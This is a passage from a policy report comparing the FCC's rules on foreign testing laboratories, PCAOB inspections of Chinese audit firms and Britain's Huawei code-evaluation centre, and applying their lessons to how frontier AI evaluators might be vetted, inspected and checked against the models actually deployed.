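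In *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr*, Carr (2026) presents the proposal as a return to the policy before 2015, when the FCC accepted only laboratories in the United States or in countries that had agreed to recognise American ones. He argues that a country should sign such an agreement if it wants its laboratories recognised. He also expects the proposal to improve the FCC's oversight, because the agency has struggled to serve legal papers on companies in some countries without one.

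This is partly trade policy, and it would affect a different set of laboratories. The table applies each test separately to three hypothetical laboratories that no prohibited entity controls in any other way.

| Laboratory | Ownership test (in force) | Jurisdiction test (not adopted) | Reciprocity test (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Ningbo, wholly owned by a German company | Accepted | Excluded | Excluded |
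| In Munich, 15 per cent owned by the Chinese state | Excluded | Accepted | Accepted |
| In Bengaluru, wholly owned by Indian investors | Accepted | Accepted | Excluded |

India is not a foreign adversary under the American rules, but it was not among the FCC's reciprocal partners when the order came out. The laboratory in Bengaluru would lose its recognition because India lacked a trade agreement, without anyone suspecting the laboratory of espionage. China could satisfy the reciprocity test by signing an agreement, but its state-owned laboratories would still fail the ownership test.

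### Cost, capacity and China's objections

Industry groups mostly accepted the security goal but wanted a narrower rule. TIC Council Americas, which represents testing companies, estimated that 70 to 80 per cent of manufacturing and testing took place in locations that the changes could affect. It suggested requiring laboratories to disclose a 10 per cent stake rather than excluding them automatically. The Telecommunications Industry Association wanted to start with laboratories wholly owned by companies on the Covered List. The FCC pointed out that this would admit a laboratory 99.99 per cent owned by such a company. It also rejected relying on disclosure alone, because it would have to investigate each owner individually and nobody could predict its decisions.

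INCOMPAS, another trade group, asked for a longer transition so that companies could find replacement laboratories. The FCC called such concerns speculative. Communications Daily's *Costs of Bad Labs Rules Should Be Minimal FCC Says* (2025) quotes the agency's finding that the rules were "highly unlikely to impose substantial harms". A year later the FCC wrote that removing laboratories had reduced the supply of testing, and argued for building more domestic capacity as a result. The industry's worry about capacity evidently had some basis, though the FCC's statement does not show that products arrived late or cost more.

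The reciprocity proposal would put much more pressure on testing capacity. Laboratories in the United States and mutual recognition countries tested about 16 per cent of devices in 2024, so they would need to handle roughly six times as many to test them all. Newer trade agreements widen the pool of eligible laboratories somewhat, and a testing company could open laboratories in Taiwan or South Korea, close to the factories. Two years may still be too short to hire engineers and build test chambers. Some of the support for the proposal comes from American laboratories that would gain business, such as Cetecom, which complained of unfair pricing by laboratories overseas.

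The FCC estimated that the faster queue would save applicants about $770,000 a year, against a cost of $16,000 for reporting where staff work. It assumed that a tenth of eligible applications would benefit and that each would save 32 hours of an engineer's time. It did not estimate the cost of moving tests to another country because it reasoned that companies would move them only if the benefits outweighed the cost. That reasoning applies to a faster queue because companies can choose not to use it, but it would not apply to a ban.

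The Chinese industry association called the use of the foreign adversary list discriminatory and said the rules went against the spirit of the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade. The FCC answered that the agreement allows for national security concerns. China's State Administration for Market Regulation also objected, telling the FCC that the disclosure of staff locations broke the agreement's principle of non-discrimination. The FCC replied that the provisions China cited do not cover the requirements that assessors must meet. In its order, the FCC then quoted the US Trade Representative's complaints about China's own record at the WTO. Those complaints may be justified, but they do not answer the legal objection.

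### A hypothetical AI evaluator

None of these rules applies to AI, and the July 2026 text of the FRONTIER Act has no ownership test for the verifiers it would license. A regulator that wanted one could borrow the FCC's. For example, it might have to apply that test to Larkfield Evaluations, an invented Boston company that tests frontier models. A foreign fund owns 12 per cent of Larkfield. Six of the company's 40 testers work in Shanghai, and it rents computing power in Malaysia from a Chinese cloud company.

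This description is not enough for a decision. The regulator would need the facts in the table.

| Feature | Larkfield could pass if | Larkfield would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| The 12 per cent shareholder | It is a Canadian pension fund, or a private Chinese investor on no American list and without state control | It belongs to a Chinese provincial government or to a company on one of the lists |
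| Special rights | No prohibited entity has more than an ordinary small shareholder's vote | A prohibited entity can choose the head of testing, even with a 3 per cent stake |
| The testers in Shanghai | They answer only to Larkfield's managers, and Larkfield discloses where they work | A prohibited entity directs Larkfield's work through them |
| The rented computing | Larkfield pays a normal price and keeps control of its data policy | The cloud company is a prohibited entity and covers most of Larkfield's costs, for example by donating the computing |

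The entry for the private Chinese investor may be the most surprising. The FCC's list of foreign adversaries names the Chinese government but not every Chinese citizen or company. If the shareholder turned out to be a provincial government, Larkfield could try to fix the problem within 30 days by getting it to reduce its stake to 9 per cent and give up any special rights. The regulator would still learn about the remaining stake if the 5 per cent reporting duty was in force.

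The testers' citizenship would not matter under the FCC's rules. Employing Chinese citizens in Boston would make no difference, but an American working in Shanghai would appear in the disclosure. The reciprocity proposal would be stricter, because it would also exclude a laboratory that "conducts testing from within" a country without an agreement. Six people running tests from Shanghai might be enough to disqualify the whole company. The computing in Malaysia would be harder to classify. Malaysia has signed a reciprocal trade agreement with the United States, but the regulator would have to decide whether a test takes place where the tester sits or where the model runs.

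The FCC's ownership test would probably miss the most serious risk. If the developer gave Larkfield a copy of the model to run on the rented machines, the cloud company might be able to copy the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone with a leaked phone design would still need factories and suppliers to make the phone, but someone with the weights has most of what they need to run the model. The test would not exclude Larkfield, because an ordinary rental contract gives the cloud company no control over it.

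The regulator should therefore find out what Larkfield receives from the developer. If the model stays on the developer's own computers and Larkfield only sends it questions, the cloud company could see at most the questions and answers, which may still be sensitive when they concern weapons or cyberattacks. If Larkfield holds the weights, the regulator would need a separate rule on where it may store and run them, and that rule should apply just as strictly to an evaluator with only American shareholders.

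## American inspections of China's financial auditors

Congress threatened to bar Chinese companies from American stock markets unless American officials could inspect the companies' auditors. China agreed to the inspections in 2022, and Chinese firms still audit Chinese companies for American investors. The FCC, by contrast, shut out China's state-owned radio laboratories without examining their work.

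### What the inspectors do

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) is a nonprofit corporation that Congress created in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. Until then American auditors had largely policed themselves. The PCAOB registers firms that audit companies listed in the United States, writes the standards for those audits, inspects the firms and punishes violations. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock markets, appoints its board and approves its budget. Listed companies and stockbrokers fund it through a compulsory fee.

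A listed company still chooses and pays its own auditor. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the PCAOB, bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but an auditor can still lose a client by being strict. Like the repeat measurements in Gujarat, inspections mainly raise the chance of catching a bad audit.

Inspectors visit firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and other firms at least every three years. They read parts of the auditor's file, interview the staff who did the work, and judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. They do not repeat the audit or question the company.

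The law applies wherever the auditor is based. In *Statement by Chair Gensler on Agreement Governing Inspections and Investigations* (2022), Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, called this a "basic bargain" for any company that wants to sell shares to the American public. More than 50 jurisdictions had accepted inspections by then, but mainland China and Hong Kong had not.

### Why China refused

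An audit file may contain contracts, bank records and board minutes, and an oil company's file may also show how much oil it expects to find. Chinese officials considered some of this information sensitive for national security, especially at state-owned companies. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022) describes 2009 rules in which China's securities regulator, the CSRC, limited American access to audit papers on those grounds. China also objected to foreign officials exercising powers on its territory. Since March 2020, its securities law has expressly forbidden foreign regulators to collect evidence there directly.

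The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB soon concluded that it was seeing too little. *PCAOB Issues Report on China, Hong Kong Determinations* (Flook, 2021) quotes the PCAOB as saying that Chinese authorities insisted on reviewing audit papers before the inspectors could have them. The PCAOB had reached agreements with more than 20 foreign authorities, so secrecy laws alone did not make inspection impossible. The harder issue was who would decide what the inspectors saw, because an inspector cannot tell whether a gap in the file is the auditor's fault if the host government can remove pages first.

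A wave of frauds hit American investors in the early 2010s. Many involved Chinese companies that had entered the market through reverse mergers, in which a private company takes over a listed shell and avoids the scrutiny of a normal share offering. The SEC tried to punish the auditors for withholding papers, and in 2015 the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks settled for $500,000 each. The firms could not have complied without breaking Chinese law, and fining them gave Beijing little reason to change that law.

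### The deadline

In April 2020 Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented a large part of its sales. Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act that December. The act put the pressure on the listed companies, and Beijing cared much more about their access to American capital than about fines on auditors.

Under the Act, the PCAOB determines whether a foreign authority's position prevents it from inspecting or investigating audit firms "completely". The SEC then identifies the listed companies that use those firms. If a company is identified for three consecutive years, the SEC must ban trading in its shares. It cannot waive the ban in response to improved relations with China or complaints from investors.

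In December 2021 the PCAOB made its first determinations, covering both mainland China and Hong Kong (PCAOB, 2021). Fifteen of the affected firms had recently signed audit reports for 191 public companies, together worth about $1.9 trillion on stock exchanges worldwide. Trading bans could have begun in 2024.

Congress shortened the period from three years to two in December 2022, after the inspections in Hong Kong had ended. People sometimes credit the shorter deadline with the agreement of August 2022, which came before the change became law. The Senate had already passed a version by then, however, so Chinese negotiators knew that they might have less time than the original Act gave them. The change mainly affects any future dispute, because China now has a year less to negotiate before the bans take effect.

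China had made some concessions before the agreement. In April 2022 the CSRC proposed to drop a rule that Chinese regulators should lead on-site inspections. That month it also began to hand over documents for three PCAOB investigations.

### Two accounts of one agreement

On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB, the CSRC and China's finance ministry signed a Statement of Protocol. They have never published it, reportedly at China's request, so outsiders have to rely on each side's account of it. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) and Gensler's statement give the American version. The Congressional Research Service compared the two sides' public statements and found that they differed on most of the important terms.

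| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of files | The PCAOB alone chooses the firms, audits and possible violations, without consulting China | Both sides discuss plans for inspections thoroughly, as part of "mutual" oversight |
| Audit papers | Inspectors see complete papers and keep what they need. They may only view some items, such as personal data | Chinese regulators obtain the papers and hand them over, subject to Chinese data law |
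| Interviews | The PCAOB has direct access to everyone who worked on the audit | Chinese officials take part |
| Use of the information | The PCAOB may pass it to the SEC | The two sides must agree on how to use and protect sensitive data |

The accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Chinese officials can deliver the papers and sit in on interviews while the Americans decide which papers to see and whom to interview. This arrangement let China say it had defended its sovereignty and the PCAOB say it had complete access. However, an accountant may speak less freely with a Chinese official in the room.

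China also eased the problem of state secrets by changing how it described audit papers. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, its position was that these papers do not generally contain state secrets or a company's underlying data.

The most sensitive companies could also avoid having their audits inspected by leaving American exchanges. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024), in *The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable (HFCA) Act*, count 13 companies controlled by China's central state-asset agency that were listed in the United States when the Act passed. All 13 have since left. Some lost their listings under a separate American ban on investment in companies linked to the Chinese military, but five, including PetroChina and China Life, announced their departure two weeks before the protocol. These departures made the protocol easier to keep because fewer companies with secrets remained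 subject to it.

### Nine weeks in Hong Kong

The PCAOB treated the first inspections as a test of the agreement. Its second *FACT SHEET* (2022), published in December, describes how more than 30 staff worked in Hong Kong from September to November, inspecting KPMG Huazhen, a mainland firm, and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong.

The inspectors deliberately picked the kinds of audits that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned enterprises. They started with five audits, then added one for each firm where it had done part of the work for another auditor. They chose an eighth after one firm disclosed new information on the first day of fieldwork. These additions are some of the best evidence of real access, because China could not have prepared for them when it signed the protocol.

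The inspectors read thousands of pages, and the PCAOB reports that nobody removed or blacked out anything. To check that they could take documents away, they asked for one batch halfway through and another at the end, and received both on time. Witnesses whom the PCAOB had named in August testified by 11 November, as scheduled.

On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its 2021 determinations, which stopped the countdown to a trading ban. The PCAOB's success is self-reported, and no outsider could check its account against the unpublished protocol. But it had little to gain from pretending to have succeeded, because Congress was impatient with China and the law allowed the PCAOB to reverse its decision at any time.

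### Seven deficient audits out of eight

The figures come from the PCAOB's *2022 Inspection KPMG Huazhen LLP* and *2022 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers*, which it released in May 2023.

| Firm | US-listed clients as main auditor | Other audits it worked on | Audits inspected | Seriously deficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPMG Huazhen | 30 | 77 | 4 | 4 |
| PwC Hong Kong | 3 | 27 | 4 | 3 |

A serious deficiency means the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, or for its part of a shared audit. In one audit, KPMG checked whether a client had properly approved changes to its computer systems, but never checked that the list of changes it sampled from was complete, so the client could have left off an unapproved change. In that audit, KPMG also accepted values for some long-lived assets without testing them for the current year, relying on the client's schedule and a valuation from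 the year before. PwC tested some of a client's controls only by asking questions about them.

None of this shows that the companies' accounts were wrong. Neither report lists an audit in which the inspection led to a correction of the financial statements or the auditor's opinion on internal controls. The PCAOB also warns that it often cannot tell whether a company's accounts are wrong, because it sees the auditor's file and the company's public reports but has no direct access to the company's books.

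The percentages are an even weaker guide to the firms' other audits. Inspectors chose files that looked risky and then concentrated on the hardest parts of each. Even if they had chosen four audits at random from a firm with serious deficiencies in only half of its audits, they would have found serious deficiencies in all four about one time in 16. The PCAOB's staff put the rate of serious deficiencies for all the firms it inspected in 2022 at roughly 40 per cent, but the mix of audits was different, and the PCAOB cautions in its reports against comparing firms.

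Erica Williams, then the PCAOB's chair, said in her statement on the reports that the rates were unacceptable but consistent with first inspections elsewhere. That is plausible, since a firm that has never been inspected has less reason to learn what inspectors look for. Her account also suited the PCAOB, which needed the results to be bad enough to justify the long fight for access but not so bad that investors panicked. Gensler had pointed out in December that the PCAOB's decision was about access to the firms, not the quality of their audits.

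### Access since 2022

China has continued to allow inspections. The two firms inspected in the first round had 40 per cent of the market among mainland and Hong Kong auditors of US-listed companies, and the PCAOB planned to inspect firms covering 99 per cent by the end of 2023. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* confirms that the PCAOB has inspected firms covering 99 per cent of the total value of US-listed Chinese companies. As of December 2025, the PCAOB's page *Board Determinations Under the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* listed no determination in effect against any jurisdiction.

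Inspections have also led to penalties. In November 2023 PwC's firms in mainland China and Hong Kong agreed to pay a total of $7 million after staff cheated on internal training tests.

In October 2026 the PCAOB's new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in mainland China, the first visit by a head of the agency. He observed inspections in Shanghai and met the head of the CSRC and a vice minister of finance in Beijing. In 2022 the Congressional Research Service had worried that China would confine the American inspectors to Hong Kong and control what they received from the mainland, so inspections in Shanghai are an improvement. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) reports that the American side promised not to lower its standards in China and that continued full access remains key to the arrangement. Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the agreement at the time of the visit,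 according to China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026).

Fried and Groswald Ozery doubt that the bargain is good for American investors. They expect only modest benefits from inspections and think China may well break its promise, at least for certain companies. More than four years of access count against that prediction but do not refute it. A company forced off American exchanges might give investors shares that trade elsewhere, or go private, and they expect American investors to lose out. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation points out that if China blocked the inspection of a single audit under a general policy, the PCAOB could in principle issue a determination against the whole jurisdiction.

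American leverage may be weakening too. US-listed Chinese companies were worth $2.2 trillion in late 2020 and $848 billion in January 2024, according to official counts cited by Fried and Groswald Ozery. Several of the biggest now also trade in Hong Kong, so losing their New York listings would hurt them less than it would have in 2020.

### Upheaval at the PCAOB

Washington has threatened the PCAOB more than Beijing has. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC. Because the PCAOB had signed the protocol, abolishing it would at least have raised the question of whether China owed the SEC the same access. The provision failed in the Senate on procedural grounds. Williams left that July, and by February 2026 the SEC had installed Logothetis and several new board members.

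Logothetis has made changing the inspections a priority. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reports that the new chair wants inspectors to use audit firms' own assessments of which clients and accounts are risky, and thinks this could allow more inspections. The firms know their clients best, but they could steer inspectors away from their worst work. In November 2026 the PCAOB divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units (Umesh, *PCAOB targets audit risks with five new specialist enforcement units*, 2026).

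### An "auditor of auditors" for AI

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body to oversee AI auditors, and the Chinese case offers one important reason to have one. KPMG Huazhen is a Chinese firm with Chinese staff, subject to Chinese law, but American investors can use its audits because an American regulator inspects them. A country that could inspect foreign AI auditors in the same way would have less need for an ownership test.

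Much of what PCAOB inspectors look for would also apply to AI audits. Suppose an auditor reviews 50 transcripts of an AI agent's work from a set the developer supplied, but never checks that the set is complete. KPMG made the same mistake with the list of system changes. An inspector could find this kind of mistake by reading the auditor's file.

Other findings would be harder for an AI inspection body to make. The two reports cite a numbered paragraph of an auditing standard for each deficiency. When the PCAOB began work in 2003, it adopted the accounting profession's existing standards and revised them over the following years. An AI body would have few standards to adopt, and if it began inspections without them, auditors could reasonably ask which rule they had broken.

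Publishing inspection results would also be difficult. The PCAOB replaces companies' names with labels such as "Issuer A", and it keeps criticisms of an audit firm's quality control secret for a year so that the firm can fix them. An AI auditor might have only three large clients, so readers would quickly work out which one "Developer A" was. The inspection body would have to either name developers or publish much less.

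Audit firms can also capture their inspectors. From 2015, KPMG's American firm hired people from the PCAOB and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, so its staff could improve those files beforehand. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle the SEC's case. An inspection body for AI would need to apply the cooling-off periods proposed for auditors to its own inspectors, and to choose which files to examine shortly before each inspection.

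The attempt to abolish the PCAOB suggests that any agreement with a foreign country should also specify who takes over an inspection body's duties if it is closed or restaffed. A government can do either for reasons that have nothing to do with the body's inspections.

### Whether the bargain would work for AI

China gave way because it wanted its companies to keep their access to the American stock market, which was worth $52.2 trillion in 2022, 2.6 times as much as the markets in mainland China and Hong Kong combined. No AI market gives either country that much power over the other. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in mainland China, so China cannot threaten to exclude them. Chinese developers want American users, but many publish their models as free downloads. A ban could stop companies from using such a model openly, but it could not remove the copies people had already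 downloaded.

The Act also had only one penalty, which China could avoid by allowing inspections. American restrictions on Chinese AI companies have many purposes, including slowing China's military development, and opening a laboratory to inspectors would not lift them. A country has little reason to accept inspection if it expects to face the same sanctions afterwards. Congress could write a narrower law that let Chinese AI services into the American market only if American inspectors could examine their auditors, but it would have to let those services in once the inspectors were satisfied.

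Chinese firms that audit US-listed companies already had to follow the PCAOB's standards, and many belonged to global networks that trained staff in similar methods. AI certifiers in China and the United States also have shared rules for management systems, in ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard doesn't provide rules for testing models.

The condition AI meets least well is that the inspected information be old. In 2022 inspectors read files on accounts for years ending mostly in 2021, and their reports came out more than a year after those years ended. Accounts that old are embarrassing at worst, but a file on a current AI model could describe its safeguards, ways around them, or training methods a rival would like to copy. Inspectors could protect most of these secrets by waiting until the developer had replaced the model. They could still judge whether the auditor had worked carefully, but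 their findings would come too late to stop a dangerous release.

View-only procedures might help with some of these files, since an inspector could read test results on the auditor's premises and leave without a copy. However, they protect a customer's name or bank details better than they protect an idea, which the inspector can remember.

Chinese AI companies seem reluctant to receive visitors. In July 2026 several refused to meet a delegation of advisers to the US Congress (Razdan, 2026, *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution*). This is weak evidence about a future bargain, because the delegation could neither offer them anything nor penalise them, and China also kept out the PCAOB until refusing had serious consequences.

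China would probably also ask for more in return. The 2022 agreement is formally reciprocal, and the CSRC's announcement, reposted by Moomoo, refers to inspections by both sides. Reciprocity required little of the United States because hardly any American companies sell shares in mainland China. In AI, equal treatment would mean letting Chinese officials read the files of the auditors who examine OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The United States has never had to accept such access in financial auditing, and the arrangement would face the same objections about sovereignty and secrecy that China raised for more than a decade.

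## The British centre that examined Huawei's equipment

Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, agreed to let British specialists read its source code because it wanted to sell to British phone and broadband companies. It agreed much sooner than China agreed to let American inspectors read Chinese auditors' files, which took more than a decade. Huawei paid for a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where staff vetted by the British government searched its products for weaknesses. The centre reported hundreds of faults, but operators kept buying from Huawei. In July 2020 the government still decided to remove the company's equipment from 5G networks.

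### An examiner inside the company

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in November 2010 under an arrangement between Huawei and the British government. Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, which worked within a yearly budget agreed with the company. In ISO's terms this was close to first-party assessment, although the state controlled much of the work.

The centre had 38 staff at the end of 2018. All needed the same level of security clearance as members of the intelligence services, and new recruits worked under escort until it was granted. Three recruits failed the vetting in 2017 and had to leave. The building held Huawei's source code, the human-readable instructions from which engineers build a product's software.

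In June 2013 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee objected that Huawei employees were checking Huawei's products. It called this self-policing and wanted GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, to employ the staff. The National Security Adviser reviewed the arrangement and kept the staff on Huawei's payroll, largely to protect their access to the company's code and engineers, but recommended a board to oversee them.

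The Oversight Board began work in early 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which is part of GCHQ, chaired it, and a senior Huawei executive was deputy chair. Other members came from government, Huawei and the operators BT and Vodafone. Under the terms of reference, printed in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018), members must work by consensus, but GCHQ makes the final decision if they disagree. GCHQ also led the appointment of the centre's senior managers, and the NCSC approved the list of products to examine. So although Huawei paid for the work, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did, it could not pick a lenient examiner.

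Every year the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked whether the centre could operate independently of Huawei's headquarters. The government paid for this audit, which covered budgets, hiring, purchasing, planning, reporting and Huawei's cooperation. Most of the problems the auditors found were small. In 2019, for example, Huawei received three reports before the NCSC or the operators did, all on issues that the centre had rated low-impact. The auditors did not judge the centre's technical work, which GCHQ reviewed separately, or whether it was wise for a supplier to own its examiner.

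### What the examiners found

According to Telecoms Tech News (2019), the 2018 report was the first in which the Board could not give assurance that the risks were under control. The table shows the centre's work in the last four years for which the Board published a report.

| Year of work | Products evaluated | Progress in matching code to products | The Board's overall finding |
|---|---|---|---|
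| 2017 | 27 | One product could be rebuilt reliably | Limited assurance |
| 2018 | 39 | Checks on the pilot products unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress by Huawei |
| 2019 | 42 | Eight builds matched | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2020 | 24 | Eight builds met the requirement | Individual faults fixed, no overall improvement in quality |

The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* provides the most detailed evidence. The examiners compared two versions of the software for a 4G base station, the later of which was meant to include Huawei's improvements. The earlier version contained 70 complete copies of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, in four different releases. Huawei had cut this to six copies in the later version, but some of the code still appeared vulnerable to ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006. With so many copies and fragments, engineers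 could easily repair one and miss another.

Huawei's own rules required programmers to avoid certain functions that can write data past the space reserved for it, an error attackers often exploit. On a part of the base station that faces the public network, about 11 per cent of direct calls to one family of copying functions used unsafe versions, as did 22 per cent of direct calls to another family. Some code redefined a safe function as an unsafe one, so a reviewer who searched for the unsafe name could miss calls to it. The Board thought some developers might be hiding bad practice instead of fixing it.

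The centre reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to operators in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. That year it also found critical flaws in fixed broadband equipment, and operators had to take what the Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* (2020) calls "extraordinary action". Huawei repaired the flaws, but the repair added a command that switched off some of the product's other defences.

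According to ITPro's *UK gov*, Huawei told the press in 2018 that it was grateful for the feedback. It later promised to spend $2 billion over five years on better engineering. The NCSC saw no credible plan for the money. It had reason to be sceptical, because it had first demanded proper control of software versions in 2010, and in 2016 Huawei had rejected a report by the centre describing many of the same problems.

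The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than the Chinese state, had caused the defects, which a range of attackers could exploit. In *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019), the law firm Skadden still thought the findings strengthened American concerns about Huawei. Both views are reasonable, because the examiners had found no sign of sabotage, but a hostile state would have little need to plant weaknesses in equipment that already had so many.

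### Whether the code matched the equipment

Network equipment runs binaries, which are files of machine instructions that engineers produce from source code using software tools. An examiner who reads the source code therefore needs to know that the binaries in the network were built from that code. Otherwise a supplier could submit harmless code for examination and ship binaries built from different code.

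The centre's method was to rebuild the product in Banbury and compare the result with the version Huawei released. The two files could differ only in ways the examiners could explain. The Board called this binary equivalence.

The first attempt, in 2011, failed because a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only the code for features that British operators had bought. Huawei did not commit to supplying all the code until December 2016, so the examiners had been reading incomplete code for about six years.

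Having the complete code did not solve the problem, because Huawei could not reliably reproduce its own products. Its build machines contained leftovers from earlier work, and some of its tools could produce different results from the same code. Huawei and the centre eventually built one broadband product repeatably, but no British operator could use that version because it depended on software that their networks lacked. The Board's evidence points to disorder rather than deliberate substitution, although the disorder made it impossible to rule substitution out.

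By the end of 2019 the centre had matched eight builds. The NCSC doubted that this would last, because Huawei treated it as a special project for Britain rather than as part of normal production. Britain's four mobile operators also used five versions of the same 5G base station, so the examiners had to analyse all five.

Because of these problems, the Board could give the National Security Adviser only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the long-term risks of Huawei's equipment. In 2018 the main reason was the missing link between code and product, and in 2019 the engineering defects became equally important. The Board did not mean that the equipment was malicious, and in 2020 it added that British networks were no more vulnerable than the year before.

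Even limited assurance depended on the centre. Its staff knew the defects in existing equipment well, so the NCSC could tell Huawei how to repair them in an emergency. The NCSC had no such knowledge of future products, and the Board warned that their risks would be harder to manage.

### The decision of July 2020

In January 2020, after two reports had given only limited assurance, the government still let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the equipment in 5G access networks, but excluded it from the most sensitive core functions. The NCSC's advice on high-risk suppliers considered their engineering quality, how far their home state could influence them, and whether that state could mount cyberattacks.

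The United States put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports, in May 2019. In May 2020 it extended the restrictions to chips that Huawei designed and other companies made with American technology, even outside the United States. The NCSC analysed the new rule and identified two problems for Britain.

The first problem was legal. The centre belonged to a company on the list, so the rule could stop Huawei from sending its own examiners the equipment and designs they needed. Moving the centre into a separate company might solve this. The second, harder problem was that Huawei would have to redesign its products around other companies' chips or make new chips with unfamiliar tools. The NCSC thought it would be extremely difficult, and perhaps impossible, for the centre to gain confidence in the resulting products.

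On 14 July the government announced that operators must stop buying Huawei's 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and remove it from their networks by the end of 2027. The NCSC advised against removing all Huawei equipment quickly, because it judged that the disruption would be more dangerous than leaving the equipment in place. It also treated fibre broadband more leniently, since Nokia was then the only other major supplier. The Oversight Board had no part in the decision.

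An entry in TelcoTitans' *All National Security Council (NSC) articles* describes the announcement as a British retreat under American pressure. The NCSC cited a real technical problem, but American policy had created that problem, so the NCSC's reasons fit the description better than they might seem to.

The government gave the decision legal force in October 2022, when it sent orders to 35 operators (UK government, *Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). The UK government's *Designation Notice under section 105Z8 of the Communications Act 2003* now put China first among the reasons. It argues that China can require Huawei's employees to act against Britain, even without the company's knowledge, and that someone could hide malicious functions in Huawei's equipment. It then lists the Board's engineering findings, the sanctions, and the danger of depending on such a large supplier.

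### What became of the centre

The centre kept operating after the ban. On 1 November 2020 Huawei transferred it to a new company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited, which was not on the Entity List but which Huawei still owned indirectly. The Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021) describes two problems from that period. Huawei's letter giving the centre's director authority over money and staff expired in December 2020, and the replacement came late. A contractual matter also limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined. The Board was satisfied that the centre had remained independent, but both problems show how much it still relied on Huawei's cooperation.

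The UK government's *Designated Vendor Direction under section 105Z1 of the Communications Act 2003* also gives the centre a continuing legal role. Operators may use the remaining Huawei equipment only after the centre has evaluated its risks, unless the government approves another arrangement. The equipment must be at least comparable in quality and security to that of other suppliers. That could be hard to judge, because as of July 2020 the NCSC had no such evaluation arrangement with any other supplier.

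The public now learns much less about this work. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* reported that no annual report had appeared since 2021. By June 2024 the government had closed the Oversight Board and replaced it with what it called "stronger departmental governance arrangements", according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*. The new arrangements may be stricter, but outsiders cannot tell without published reports.

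### Whether the audit worked

The NCSC regarded the discovery of so many faults as a sign of "the model working properly", and the record supports this. A centre that Huawei owned and paid for repeatedly published findings that hurt Huawei's business, and the Board, including its Huawei members, approved the reports unanimously. The examiners needed British security clearance to keep their jobs, and GCHQ chose their managers, so they had little to gain from pleasing headquarters. Huawei also repaired the individual faults, and in 2020 it dealt with every vulnerability the centre reported, as the NCSC expected.

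The opposing view is that the centre was examining the wrong thing. Britain worried most about what the Chinese state might one day order Huawei to do, and examining source code could not answer that. A deliberate weakness can look exactly like a programmer's mistake, and a later update can make a safe product harmful. On this view Huawei could never have passed, because bad findings counted against the company and good ones would not have eased the fear of the Chinese state.

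This second view explains the legal notice of 2022 well, but it does not fit January 2020, when ministers knew about both the Chinese state and the bad engineering and still let Huawei in. They relied on the centre to find weaknesses and on the 35 per cent limit to contain the damage if Huawei turned hostile. The ban is also poor evidence that the audit had failed, since American sanctions had already disrupted the audit. The audit did fail, in ten years, to get Huawei to raise its general standard of engineering, though Britain learned a great deal about that engineering from it.

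### Matching an examined AI model to the deployed one

An AI evaluator could guard against a substitution like PIP's by comparing digital fingerprints of the tested and deployed models, which will differ if even one weight has changed. In one respect this is easier than matching Huawei's code, because a model's weights are already in the form that runs, so the evaluator does not have to rebuild anything.

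However, two chatbots with the same weights can behave differently, because a chatbot also depends on hidden instructions, filters, connected tools and the software that runs the model. A developer could remove a filter that blocks questions about weapons without changing the weights. The evaluator would need a record of all these parts, much as the examiners in Banbury needed all of Huawei's code, and would have to check it again after every update. Even legitimate changes to the weights, such as those that make a model cheaper to run, would mean that the weights no longer matched.

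Rebuilding a model would be much harder than rebuilding Huawei's software. To confirm that a developer had trained a model only on the data it declared, an evaluator would have to repeat the training. For a frontier model, that would be enormously expensive, and small differences in computation could still produce different weights. The evaluator can establish which model it tested, but it must mostly trust the developer's records of how the model was trained.

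The fingerprint must also come from someone the evaluator trusts. If the developer offers the model as a download, anyone can compute its fingerprint, and a buyer can run the exact file the evaluator examined. If the model runs only on the developer's computers, the developer could report the approved model's fingerprint while serving a different model, unless the evaluator has a technical way to check the machines. Even a proven match does not show whether the product is secure, as the Board warned about Huawei's code.

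## Testing AI models across the US–China divide

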